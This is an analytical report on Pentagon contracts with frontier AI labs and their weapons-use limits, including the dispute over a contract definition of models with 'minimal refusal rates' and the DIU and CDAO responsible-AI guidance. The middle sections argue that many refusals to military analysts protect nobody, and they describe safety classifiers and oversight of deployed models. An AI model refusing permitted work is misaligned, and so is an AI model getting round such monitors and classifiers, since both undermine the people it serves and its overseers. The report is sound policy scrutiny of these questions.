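In July 2025 CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's agreement dated from June. The companies were to develop AI agents, which carry out multistep tasks with little supervision, for warfighting, intelligence and office work.

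In its June announcement, OpenAI described a tamer project that included health care for service members, data on purchases and cyber defense, and said that every use had to be consistent with its usage policies. A company official told Breaking Defense (2025) that those policies prohibited using OpenAI's models to develop or use weapons. The announcement doesn't show whether the contract contained this rule, but OpenAI at least believed it could hold the Pentagon to a restriction stricter than the law.

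CDAO disclosed little about testing. A defense official would not tell DefenseScoop whether the office had checked the four models before making the awards, and said only that it would assess risks during the prototype work and follow "risk management practices" (*Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*). Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the official should simply have said that the office would work with the companies on testing.

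Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer and now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, told DefenseScoop that proper testing takes much longer than CDAO had spent, and that the four models would probably fall short of the usual standards for critical military systems. A prototype that nobody relies on may not need such tests, but Khlaaf argued that even experiments are risky if engineers train a model further on military data, because outsiders may be able to extract the data from the model's answers.

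Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its model weights. Shanahan said the government could do a lot more if it had them. A lab that keeps its weights can still repair and perhaps monitor its model, but the Pentagon's testers then have to examine the model without access to the weights, which somewhat limits independent testing.

### Why the $200 million figure misleads

The $200 million in a Pentagon agreement is the most the Pentagon may spend, so it is not directly comparable to the prices of purchases the PLA has already awarded. That limit is almost 800 times the average PLA award with a published price, which was about $256,000.

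The Pentagon committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI when it signed the agreement, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a copy of the public award record. At the end of March 2026, a month after OpenAI had agreed to put its models on classified networks, the record listed the award's maximum value as $1,999,999. A July 2025 agreement with the San Francisco company AIQ Phase also has a $200 million ceiling and an award of $1,999,998, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590015*. OpenAI's largest public federal payment came from a separate $3.5 million contract with U.S. Cyber Command, according to Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*.

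OpenAI's agreement is about eight times the average PLA award in money committed. Even that comparison is shaky, because both countries leave classified spending out of their public records, and a PLA unit that downloads a free model pays only for installation and hardware. OpenAI's $2 million may not include what the Pentagon pays for classified use, or OpenAI may be doing that work for very little in the hope of larger orders.

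The gap between the ceiling and the payments also affects bargaining. A lab that holds out for a safety clause risks possible future revenue, but the public record so far shows little current revenue from these agreements. Fear of losing current revenue is therefore a weak explanation for what the labs conceded in 2026.

### What the released pages contain

In September 2026, The Intercept published findings from more than 400 pages of contract documents. It had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes the July 2025 agreements, some later amendments and one contract for classified use, with OpenAI.

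All four of the 2025 agreements commit the companies and the Pentagon to exchange information:

- The Pentagon may give the companies benchmark datasets for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI.
- The companies give feedback on those plans and brief officials on how their models perform and what later models may be able to do.
- Engineers and policy experts from the companies take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants work through a simulated situation.
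- The companies forecast the risks of coming models and features, so that these don't take the Pentagon by surprise.

Google also agreed to lead seminars on the "responsible AI" deployment of its tools, and to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI.

Under these clauses, safety norms can spread mostly through people and shared methods. A lab engineer at a tabletop exercise might explain that a model becomes unreliable when an enemy feeds it false reports, and an officer might then change a procedure. But the companies promised only to meet, brief and advise. The Intercept doesn't report any requirement that a weapons program act on their advice, so the clauses don't show that any norms did spread.

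The most concrete item is the benchmark datasets, which the military gives to the labs. DIU and CDAO had earlier asked vendors to deliver evaluation data along with their models. Under the 2025 agreements, the Pentagon can also supply the test and so decide what counts as a good result. A lab that receives a benchmark for spotting missile launchers in satellite images will probably make its model better at spotting them. That improvement makes a weapon that uses the model more reliable, but it does not require the lab's views on acceptable use.

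Risk forecasting is closer to the labs' own safety work, since they try to predict dangerous capabilities before releasing a model. Khlaaf objects that the labs' forecasts have had little evidence behind them and have focused on risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. Khlaaf also considers it a conflict of interest for a supplier to assess its own product, and wants independent assessors. The objection is strongest if a forecast replaces a test, but an engineer's warning about a known fault is useful even when the engineer works for the supplier.

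It is unclear how much testing the labs must do. OpenAI's later documents list "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement" of its models as a deliverable, but The Intercept reports no pass mark and no duty to red-team the models (have experts try to make them misbehave).

The redactions cover some of the most important parts of the contracts. As the project expanded, the Pentagon added new deliverables and then blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also redacted everything under the heading "System Oversight" in OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026. That section could give OpenAI a right to monitor its models or give the Pentagon control over what OpenAI may see.

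The Intercept found no such section in the released documents on Google and xAI. This is weak evidence that the companies differ, because the government had not yet handed over their contracts for classified use.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

One of the released documents is an updated version of OpenAI's agreement, numbered P00003. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), it lists the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables and defines them as OpenAI models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003.

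OpenAI denies that it accepted the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the released text appeared to be an earlier draft that the Pentagon had proposed. According to Evans, OpenAI rejected the language, the Pentagon agreed to remove it, and the signed contract does not include it.

The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of the pages it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the lawsuit first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the site to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to the under secretary for research and engineering, was not sure but suggested that the document might be a draft. Tiedeman promised a full explanation but then stopped responding.

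Days later, the Justice Department lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the government would share the "correct document" later. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have released the final text.

OpenAI's account is plausible, since a records office can easily release the wrong file, and the Pentagon now supports it. But both have an interest in the outcome, and neither has produced the document that would settle the matter. Bliss's use of the word "active" leaves open the possibility that an earlier contract contained the phrase, although OpenAI's denial covers every contract it has signed. The later version, from February 27, has the same heading about Mission Models, but everything under it is redacted. The Intercept, which is suing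 OpenAI over copyright, also has a stake, but it reported the denials at length.

Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon proposed the language. Hegseth's January memorandum did not make clear whether trained refusals counted as constraints the department must not accept. The draft suggests at least some officials wanted to remove most refusals, whatever the memorandum meant. The definition appears under a heading about testing, so testers might have counted each refusal as a fault.

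The phrase is ambiguous. The released text sets no number and lists no requests that the model should still refuse, so a model could fit the phrase by refusing only to help with war crimes or by refusing nothing. Khlaaf thinks it probably means a model with little or no safeguards. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it for help prioritizing targets for drone strikes. An intelligence analyst who reads about bombs for work would run into many refusals that protect nobody, and a request to reduce those would be reasonable.

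If OpenAI's account is right, the episode also shows that a lab could refuse a Pentagon demand and still get the contract. The Pentagon was less flexible about use restrictions.

### OpenAI's terms for classified networks

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only frontier model on the military's most sensitive networks. Anthropic would not permit its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon began looking for alternatives. In mid-February, OpenAI told Axios that classified work would require a new or modified agreement (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026). It signed one on February 27 and published parts of it the next day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed".

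OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) announces three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract language that OpenAI published is weaker. It begins by allowing the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes". Its ban on using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

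What that clause prohibits depends on what law and policy already require. No American law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons, as Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, has pointed out. Department policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can satisfy by setting an area, a time limit and a kind of target. The clause excludes almost nothing unless that standard counts as requiring "human control", and even then it excludes only what the directive already does.

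The contract may still add something by preserving today's rules. OpenAI argues that its models must stay within the current standards even if the Pentagon later changes its policies, because the contract refers to those policies as they exist now. The published language only partly supports this. The sentence requiring rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems cites the directive by its date, January 25, 2023, but the sentence on human control mentions law, regulation and policy without a date.

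This difference could soon matter, since Trump has ordered a new version of the directive. If the new version weakens the testing rules, OpenAI can argue that the old ones still apply to its models, which would limit the Pentagon. The same argument would be harder to make about human control.

OpenAI won a somewhat stronger term on surveillance. After a public backlash, the two sides added language on March 2 that rules out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial brokers. The law is unclear on large-scale analysis of such data, a gap that experts had pointed out in Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026). The Pentagon had not formally signed the addition a day later, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Evans said in September that the signed agreement reflects all three red lines. If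 so, the Pentagon will sometimes accept a limit beyond what the law clearly requires. The published terms contain no comparable limit on weapons.

OpenAI relies mainly on technical safeguards. Its models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a computer aboard a drone. OpenAI operates what it calls a safety stack, which includes classifiers (programs that scan a model's inputs or outputs for forbidden uses). It has said it will not supply models without safety training. Engineers with security clearances work alongside military users, and cleared safety researchers are supposed to stay involved.

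The released amendment confirms part of this. It provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, where they help government staff install and use the system. That is different from checking how the military uses it, and any checking duties may be in the redacted section on oversight.

### Google, xAI and the May agreements

xAI reached its deal a few days before OpenAI. A defense official confirmed to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) that the company had agreed to let the military use its Grok model on classified systems for all lawful purposes. xAI has published no terms, and nothing is known about any safeguards or staff it provides. It was also competing in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software, whereas OpenAI was taking part only to turn spoken commands into digital instructions.

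Google signed its Pentagon contract on April 27, despite a protest letter from more than 600 employees. The contract reportedly states that the system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, which cites reporting by The Information, the agreement also gives Google no right to control or veto what the government lawfully does with the system. The "not intended for" wording states an aim without prohibiting these uses, and the lack of a veto leaves little doubt about that. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly complained that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

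Google's deal gives the Pentagon API access, according to a company spokesperson quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). With API access, a customer normally sends requests to a model without holding its weights. That could let Google run filters and fix faults, but the known terms don't show whether it does, or whose staff operate the servers. The departure of two researchers in October renewed questions about how Google oversees this work, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

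On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its Secret and Top Secret networks for "lawful operational use". The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (2026) names SpaceX (which had merged with xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It gives no contract terms and mentions no safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to OpenAI's and xAI's.

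Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements. She also asked whether they were identical, whether the Pentagon had offered any company terms it had denied to Anthropic, and whether the terms OpenAI published in February still applied. She requested a response by July 20, but none appears to be public, so OpenAI's terms may have changed since February.

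| Company | Known limit on weapons use | Does it go beyond existing rules? | Known safeguards and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | Possibly on testing, if the 2023 rules stay in force for its models | Cloud only; own filters; cleared engineers and researchers |
| Google | "Not intended" for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | No | API access; filters and staff unknown |
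| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | None beyond lawful use | No | Unknown |
| Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Reflection | None beyond lawful use | No sign that it does | Unknown |

Two of the companies in the May agreements, Nvidia and Reflection, could supply models that the Pentagon can run and alter itself. Nvidia has released open-source language models, and Reflection is a startup that makes open-source AI, though it had not released a model when Warren wrote. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that it was unclear which products the agreements cover. If the Pentagon does receive such models, the contracts may still impose duties on both sides, but the makers will have no more technical control than DeepSeek has over a copy of its model on a PLA server.

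The change in OpenAI's terms fits the view that leaders decide which norms survive better than the view that institutions do. OpenAI dealt with CDAO in both 2025 and 2026, and the 2026 terms amended the 2025 agreement. In June 2025 the company's usage policies ruled out weapons. Hegseth banned usage-policy constraints in January 2026, and by February OpenAI had accepted use for all lawful purposes. The move to classified networks may also explain part of the change, since the all-lawful-purposes requirement was, as Axios reported that month, "hardly relevant" to unclassified work.

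OpenAI obtained filters, a cloud-only rule and a role for its researchers from the same Pentagon leadership that gave Google no veto. Unless Google and xAI have similar unpublished terms, contract terms depend partly on what the supplier asks for, as well as on who leads the Pentagon.

### Can technical safeguards replace contractual limits?

OpenAI argues that its safeguards protect its red lines better than a usage policy would. A usage policy works only if the supplier learns of violations, and a supplier to a classified network may never learn of them. A filter can block a prohibited request immediately, without anyone having to leak the violation or sue over it. OpenAI also claims that other labs reduced their models' guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. If so, those labs depended largely on the customer's promise to comply.

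Meta's experience with ChatBIT shows how little a restriction achieves when the supplier cannot enforce it. The rule against edge deployment is particularly strong because it doesn't require anyone to interpret a request. A drone that has lost its data link cannot use a model running in a distant data center.

But cloud-only deployment doesn't keep a model out of decisions about force. Suppose an analyst asks a model in the cloud to rank forty buildings by how likely each is to contain a missile launcher. A filter that scans the request and the answer can't detect whether an officer will spend an hour checking the list or approve it in a minute. Human judgment over force depends on what people do after the model has answered, so a safeguard inside the model can protect that judgment only indirectly. A contract could require the officer to check the list, but someone would have to be present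 to see whether that happens. OpenAI's cleared staff might be able to do this if their duties include oversight.

Whether technical safeguards stay in place also depends on the contract. OpenAI states that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, but it also lets the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. If a filter blocked a lawful request to help plan a strike, OpenAI could cite its discretion and the Pentagon its right of use, and the published language doesn't settle which would prevail. OpenAI has said that it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but a lawful strike would probably not break them. According to ChatAI's *OpenAI Secures Deal to Deploy AI Models on Pentagon's Classified Networks*, Altman told employees that the government would not force the company to override a model's refusal. This account is secondhand, and the published excerpts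 do not include the promise.

OpenAI's position weakened in June, when Trump ordered agencies to stop suppliers from blocking systems that troops depend on or materially changing them without approval. A new classifier that stops a model from answering targeting questions could violate both rules. The safeguards most likely to last under the order are the ones the Pentagon would have chosen anyway. For example, it would probably approve a classifier that catches false reports before they reach a commander.

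In a Verge report that TechYes reproduces, a person familiar with the Pentagon's negotiations said that every one of OpenAI's terms amounts to allowing whatever is technically legal. That description is roughly right about the published language on weapons, but it omits the cloud-only rule and the filters, which restrict the military in practice as long as they stay in place.

Others doubt that suppliers should set these limits. Khlaaf, who criticized the request for minimal refusals, is also worried that private corporations decide matters of warfare that are ultimately the state's responsibility. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar quoted in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), calls the current arrangement "regulation by contract" and questions whether it suits issues such as autonomous weapons. A law would apply to all eight companies and remain in force if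 the Pentagon changed suppliers. Congress has not passed one, so a lab that gives up its contractual limits can rely only on the Pentagon's own policies.

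## What projects at the Defense Innovation Unit and university centers did

OpenAI got its safeguards on classified networks through negotiation. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) had earlier tried to write a set of safety questions that any supplier could answer, including companies too small to bargain. In November 2021 it published its Responsible AI Guidelines, which it wrote with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC).

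Jared Dunnmon, who worked on the guidelines at DIU, told Federal News Network that there was "a wide gap" between stating the Pentagon's 2020 principles and acting on them in a given program. Some of the demand for the guidelines came from commercial companies that wanted to know how to work with the Pentagon, according to Emerj, a market research firm. DIU wrote the guidelines only for its own programs, according to the 960th Cyberspace Wing's *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*.

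### What the worksheets contain

A project team fills in one worksheet for each phase of a project. MeriTalk, a trade publication, describes planning as designing a system for a given problem, development as writing and evaluating its code, and deployment as using it in practice. The main questions are:

- *Planning*: What is the task, how will the team measure success, and what is the baseline? Who owns the data, and do they suit the task? Who will use the system, who else could it harm, and who is responsible for the mission? How will the team find errors and return to an earlier version?
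- *Development*: How will the team prevent people from manipulating the data or the outputs? Who may change the system and certify the change? How can users check what it tells them, and how will someone audit it?
- *Deployment*: Do the task and the incoming data still match the plan? Does the system still pass its tests? Have new harms appeared?

The company, the military partner and DIU's program manager must all contribute answers. Participants in DIU's training workshop practice this on an imaginary pizza-delivery drone, but the Navy's mine-hunting drones, which Beck and Plumb described, are closer to a weapons program. Suppose a company offers DIU software that finds mines in the images these drones collect.

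In the planning phase, the Navy might define the task as flagging objects for an operator to examine. It could measure the share of mines missed and the number of false alarms per square mile, and compare both with a trained analyst's results. The company would explain where its training images came from and whether it may use them for this purpose. They would work out together who a mistake could harm. A missed mine could sink a ship whose captain thought the channel was clear, while a false alarm might waste a few hours. They would also agree on when to go back to the previous model or to human analysts.

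During development, the engineers would consider how an enemy might disguise a mine or tamper with the training images. The team would name the person who approves changes to the model. It would also decide what an operator needs to see to check a detection, which could be as simple as the original image beside the label.

After deployment, the Navy moves the drones to waters with a rockier seabed, and false alarms rise. The team should notice, because it has to keep checking whether new images resemble the training data. It can then retrain the model or go back to the old one. It should also reconsider the harms, since operators who see hundreds of false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

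The real drones had this problem in new waters, and better planning could have prepared the Navy for it. But a worksheet would not have fixed the separated networks that delayed the updates. The questions also help a team decide only how an operator checks a detection. Others make the largest decision about human judgment, which is whether the drone may destroy a mine without human approval.

### Two case studies, neither of them a weapon

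DIU published two case studies of the guidelines in use. One was about predictive health, in which software analyzes medical data to help doctors. The other was about foreign malign influence, meaning covert attempts by other governments to sway opinion or decisions.

In *New Guidelines Help Operationalize The Defense Department's "Ethical Principles for AI"*, Quantifind, a data analysis company that took part, draws two technical lessons from DIU's report. A larger language model may perform better but bring new biases and irregular behavior, so a team should weigh the gain against those problems. A team should also keep measuring both the individual models and the whole system, because a model that performs well alone can still contribute to a bad result.

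Quantifind also wrote that the guidelines mirrored many practices it already followed. This is good evidence that the guidelines resembled commercial practice, but it suggests that they changed little at Quantifind. The company had an interest in praising a customer's program and its own part in it. The case studies don't compare these projects with similar ones that didn't use the worksheets, so they can't show whether the questions made either system more accurate or less harmful.

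Neither project generalizes easily to weapons. A doctor and a patient usually agree that a wrong diagnosis is a harm. With a weapon, harm to the target is the purpose, so the people filling in the worksheet first have to decide whose harm counts. Software that looks for foreign influence is somewhat closer to the weapons case, because it could wrongly accuse people who are only expressing their opinions. DIU used the guidelines more widely, including on underwater autonomy, but it chose two less contentious projects to write up.

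### Eleven vendors in 2022

The Defense Innovation Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* provides the best evidence on how the guidelines worked. Eleven vendors tried the worksheets on active prototypes that year. DIU does not name the projects, so outsiders can't tell whether any was a weapon.

Many vendors' first answers were too short for DIU to judge whether the program followed the principles. DIU estimated that each worksheet takes two to six hours, and longer for risky projects. At that rate, all three take six to 18 hours, which is very little for a prototype contract of about $5 million, DIU's average in fiscal 2024. Reviewing the answers took far more labor. Each project had a program manager and a technical expert from DIU, helped by a team of technical and ethics specialists, and DIU called the demand for staff "considerable". An office without such a team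 would struggle to review projects this way.

DIU therefore recommended that program managers include this work in the contract's statement of work, so that companies could plan and price it. It also wanted a quick way to sort projects by risk before deciding how much review each one needed.

Some companies asked their lawyers whether the guidelines were law. They are not, but a contract can oblige a company to follow them, usually by requiring worksheets that DIU accepts. DIU wanted vendors to report weaknesses without fear of legal trouble, and wrote that the process succeeds if it identifies and documents problems, even unsolved ones. A year earlier, a DIU spokesperson had called the same guidelines "highly prescriptive", according to VentureBeat's *Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021).

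The worksheets are more useful when teams report faults honestly than when they write reassuring answers to pass. But a team can complete every worksheet without changing a requirement, test, design or operating procedure, and then no norm has reached the program. The review gives no example of a system that a team redesigned or stopped because of a worksheet answer.

DIU found that companies with a good grasp of responsible AI tended to perform better overall, and suggested favoring them in competitions. If that is right, the military has a practical reason of its own to keep the guidelines. But DIU published no figures, and 11 vendors are too few for much confidence. A well-run engineering firm would probably do well on both the worksheets and the product, so the worksheets may not have caused the better performance.

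The weakest part of the process was monitoring after deployment. Military customers rarely set aside money for it, and to DIU's knowledge, nobody in the defense establishment had yet audited a deployed AI system. In many cases the Pentagon had neither the staff nor the tools to monitor a vendor's system, so the work fell to the vendor by default. Vendors can't do this on a classified network unless they have access to it.

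DIU was trying to fix this when it wrote the review. It and the Navy were buying tools to monitor and explain models, and DIU hoped to add them to the Overmatch Software Armory, the Navy's shared software platform. This is probably related to the later work that cut the time needed to update the mine-hunting drones to days. A tool that warns engineers when a model receives unfamiliar data is more likely than a worksheet to stay in use after a change of leadership, because program offices need it to keep their systems working.

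### When the supplier holds the evidence

The review also describes a vendor that did not want to explain how it checked for unintended bias, because the answer might reveal commercially sensitive details of its algorithm. DIU promised to keep the answers confidential and to ask permission before sharing them, unless the law required disclosure. It also said it did not need the source code and would accept a description of the metrics the vendor used in training and deployment. The vendor agreed.

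This was a sensible compromise for a worksheet but would be inadequate for an independent test. The company told DIU how it measured bias, but DIU could not repeat the measurement without the data. The promise of confidentiality could also keep another office from learning about the same fault.

A tester might need information about training data and certain license rights, as well as access to a commercial model. Suppose the Army wants to know whether a model can recognize tanks in snow. If the company discloses its training data, the tester can check whether the data include any snow. Otherwise the Army has to collect its own winter images and test the model on them. Even a high score may then mislead, because the model may have been trained on some of those images and memorized them. The tester also needs the right to publish results inside the Pentagon and to repeat the test when the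 company changes the model. A license might withhold the training data or either of these rights.

Under ordinary purchasing rules, the Pentagon generally buys commercial software under the same license the company offers its other customers, few of whom need to test how the product behaves when an enemy tries to fool it. DIU can use an other transaction agreement to negotiate for more access, but it has to do so before signing, and the company may charge for it.

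Access was still a problem in 2025, when GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon. An Air Force respondent reported that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). A Marine Corps respondent said the Pentagon's responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. So even if a company disclosed everything about its model, testers on those systems might lack the tools to examine it.

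Vendors have good reasons to guard information about their models, since a competitor could learn a lot from a list of training data. DIU also found them reluctant to share how they deploy and update their models. But secrecy can also protect a poor product. Giving a few cleared testers confidential access would meet most of the commercial objection, but no one else would see the results.

CDAO later wrote some of these lessons into a checklist for buyers, *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*. It advises them to settle usage rights, access to data and access for auditing the model, and to agree who is accountable if a purchased system fails. It also advises them to budget for monitoring, retraining and tests of how people work with the system. The checklist assumes that buyers have enough leverage to get these terms. GAO found that Pentagon policy does not require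 officials to collect lessons from AI purchases, including which data-rights or testing terms worked.

### From DIU's worksheets to CDAO's toolkit

The checklist is part of the Responsible AI Toolkit, which CDAO released inside the Pentagon in September 2023 and later to the public. CDAO built the toolkit on DIU's guidelines and worksheets, a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and an engineering standard from the IEEE, a professional association. Ideas from a small purchasing office and civilian standards bodies thus became guidance for the whole Pentagon.

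The toolkit helps users choose assessments and points them to software that may help. Its questions are often more specific than the 2020 principles. In CDAO's *Responsibility Flows Questionnaire*, for instance, a team must name who tracks changes in the conditions of use, who decides to roll back a model and who decides to shut down the system. A weapons program that wrote the answers into its operating procedures would have adopted a real safety norm. The answers would also be compatible with Trump's June 2026 order, because the military would still decide whether to shut down the system.

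The toolkit brought the guidance to more offices, but the guidance became less binding because CDAO described the toolkit as a voluntary process. A DIU contract could require completed worksheets, whereas a program manager elsewhere in the Pentagon could ignore the toolkit.

The toolkit could still have influenced autonomous weapons through their senior review. Under Directive 3000.09, reviewers must see a plan for following the 2020 principles, and the slides *DAGR SHIELD and the DoD RAI Toolkit* connect the toolkit with that process. A program office could use its toolkit answers as the plan. The Pentagon keeps the reviews secret, so outsiders don't know whether any office has done this.

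CDAO's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability program also develops public software for testing AI and gathering evidence of its reliability, according to the office's *Statement on DoD 2024*. Such software is easier to turn into a requirement than a question about harm, because a tester can run it on a model.

On December 11, 2024, CDAO launched a generative AI version of the toolkit, described in *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). It gave project leaders assessments and tools for putting an earlier Pentagon memorandum on generative AI into practice. CDAO had this written guidance about seven months before it agreed to buy generative AI models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The public contract documents do not show whether it applied the guidance to the four companies.

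The Responsible AI Working Council, which coordinated responsible AI efforts across the Pentagon, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials told GAO that they had other priorities, including work on the generative AI toolkit. Officials in four parts of the department told GAO that they ran into problems during the gap that the council could have helped with. Air Force officials, for example, were setting up their own oversight and had trouble learning what others did.

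### Who still uses the guidance in 2026

In September 2026, CDAO's *Responsible AI* page still offered both toolkits and stated that the Pentagon does not develop or deploy AI that conflicts with its ethical principles. DIU does not appear to have formally withdrawn its own guidelines, but its current director did not mention them in testimony in May, and there is little recent evidence that projects use them. The guidance therefore seems to be available but not a priority.

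GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, gives a better idea of what programs do. Congress's auditors asked each of ten components, including the armed services, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, about one AI project. The results, as reported in EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), include the following:

- In four projects, respondents reported no requirements that matched the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets.
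- Respondents for seven projects expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, while three did not know.
- Six offices had identified operational risks, and four had not.
- Nine components had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so.

Oversight bodies are easier to create than requirements, which may explain why nine components had made progress on oversight bodies while four of the ten projects lacked matching requirements. The ten projects included weapons-related systems for countering camouflage and recognizing targets, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). The published results do not show whether these systems were among the four.

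GAO warned that ten projects cannot represent the department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and probably had more. The answers were also self-reported, and a project can test carefully without using the department's terms. Still, 40 percent of this small sample had no matching requirements more than three years after the Pentagon adopted a plan to create them, which suggests that voluntary guidance had not worked very well.

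The office responsible for that guidance, CDAO, had too few people to do much to implement it. A 2023 memorandum authorized ten responsible AI positions there, including an ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to hire more people while CDAO reorganized. As of April, CDAO had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI.

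CDAO's staff losses went well beyond this team. In 2025 one official told DefenseScoop that the organization was "clearly in crisis", as leaders and technical staff left by choice or through the administration's cuts. In August 2025 the deputy secretary moved the office under research and engineering, so its head no longer reported directly to the deputy secretary.

Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum then made the ban on usage-policy constraints part of what the Pentagon means by responsible AI. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) found no mention of ethical use in the memorandum. In a passage quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, Hegseth also told CDAO to align all existing AI guidance with the new policy. Under that order, a toolkit question about usage rights could prompt an official to demand that a supplier drop its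 restrictions.

In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's redesigned website lists only two officials and that Pentagon spokespeople declined to confirm who runs the Maven program. Stanley, who heads the office, said existing programs would continue without interruption. It is unclear whether that includes responsible AI work.

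The decline began before Hegseth's memorandum, and even before he took office. The toolkit was voluntary from the start, the council stopped meeting in late 2024, and GAO conducted its survey in the summer of 2025. Political leaders made a weak system weaker, but it was more likely weak to begin with because earlier leaders published guidance without requiring programs to use it or funding enough people to help them. The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staffing problem, but GAO has not yet confirmed action on either.

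### Testing at university laboratories

University laboratories and federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) can keep working on a problem after a program office has lost interest. The clearest case is Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which is an FFRDC rather than a university-affiliated research center. It helped write the Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines, and its later work for the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office shows how a safety idea can move from civilian research to a military program.

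*Implementing Responsible, Human-Centered AI* (2022), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), presents a rule for preventing accidents. Actions that make a system safe should be easy, and actions that could make it dangerous should be hard. SEI took the rule from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who had studied the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software faults gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. For an armed drone, the rule would mean that an operator could stop an attack with one button but would have to take several deliberate steps to start one.

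The public record of harm analysis is longer. SEI and DIU included it in the planning worksheet they produced in 2021, which vendors used on real prototypes in 2022. DIU found that questions about possible harms could require long answers, so a standard form would help. The Software Engineering Institute's *Impact Assessment / Harms Analysis Templates* (2023) describes a project SEI began in August 2023 to write one for CDAO. In its toolkit, released the next month, CDAO tells buyers to budget for continuous modeling of harms. The method therefore passed from researchers to commercial prototypes and then to department-wide guidance. The public record does not show that the Pentagon has changed any weapon because of a harm analysis.

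UARCs have also taken part in tests that come closer to combat. In August 2020, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) hosted the AlphaDogfight Trials for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. AI pilots from eight teams, including one from the Georgia Tech Research Institute, fought one another in simulated F-16s. The AI pilot from Heron Systems, a small company, won and then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0.

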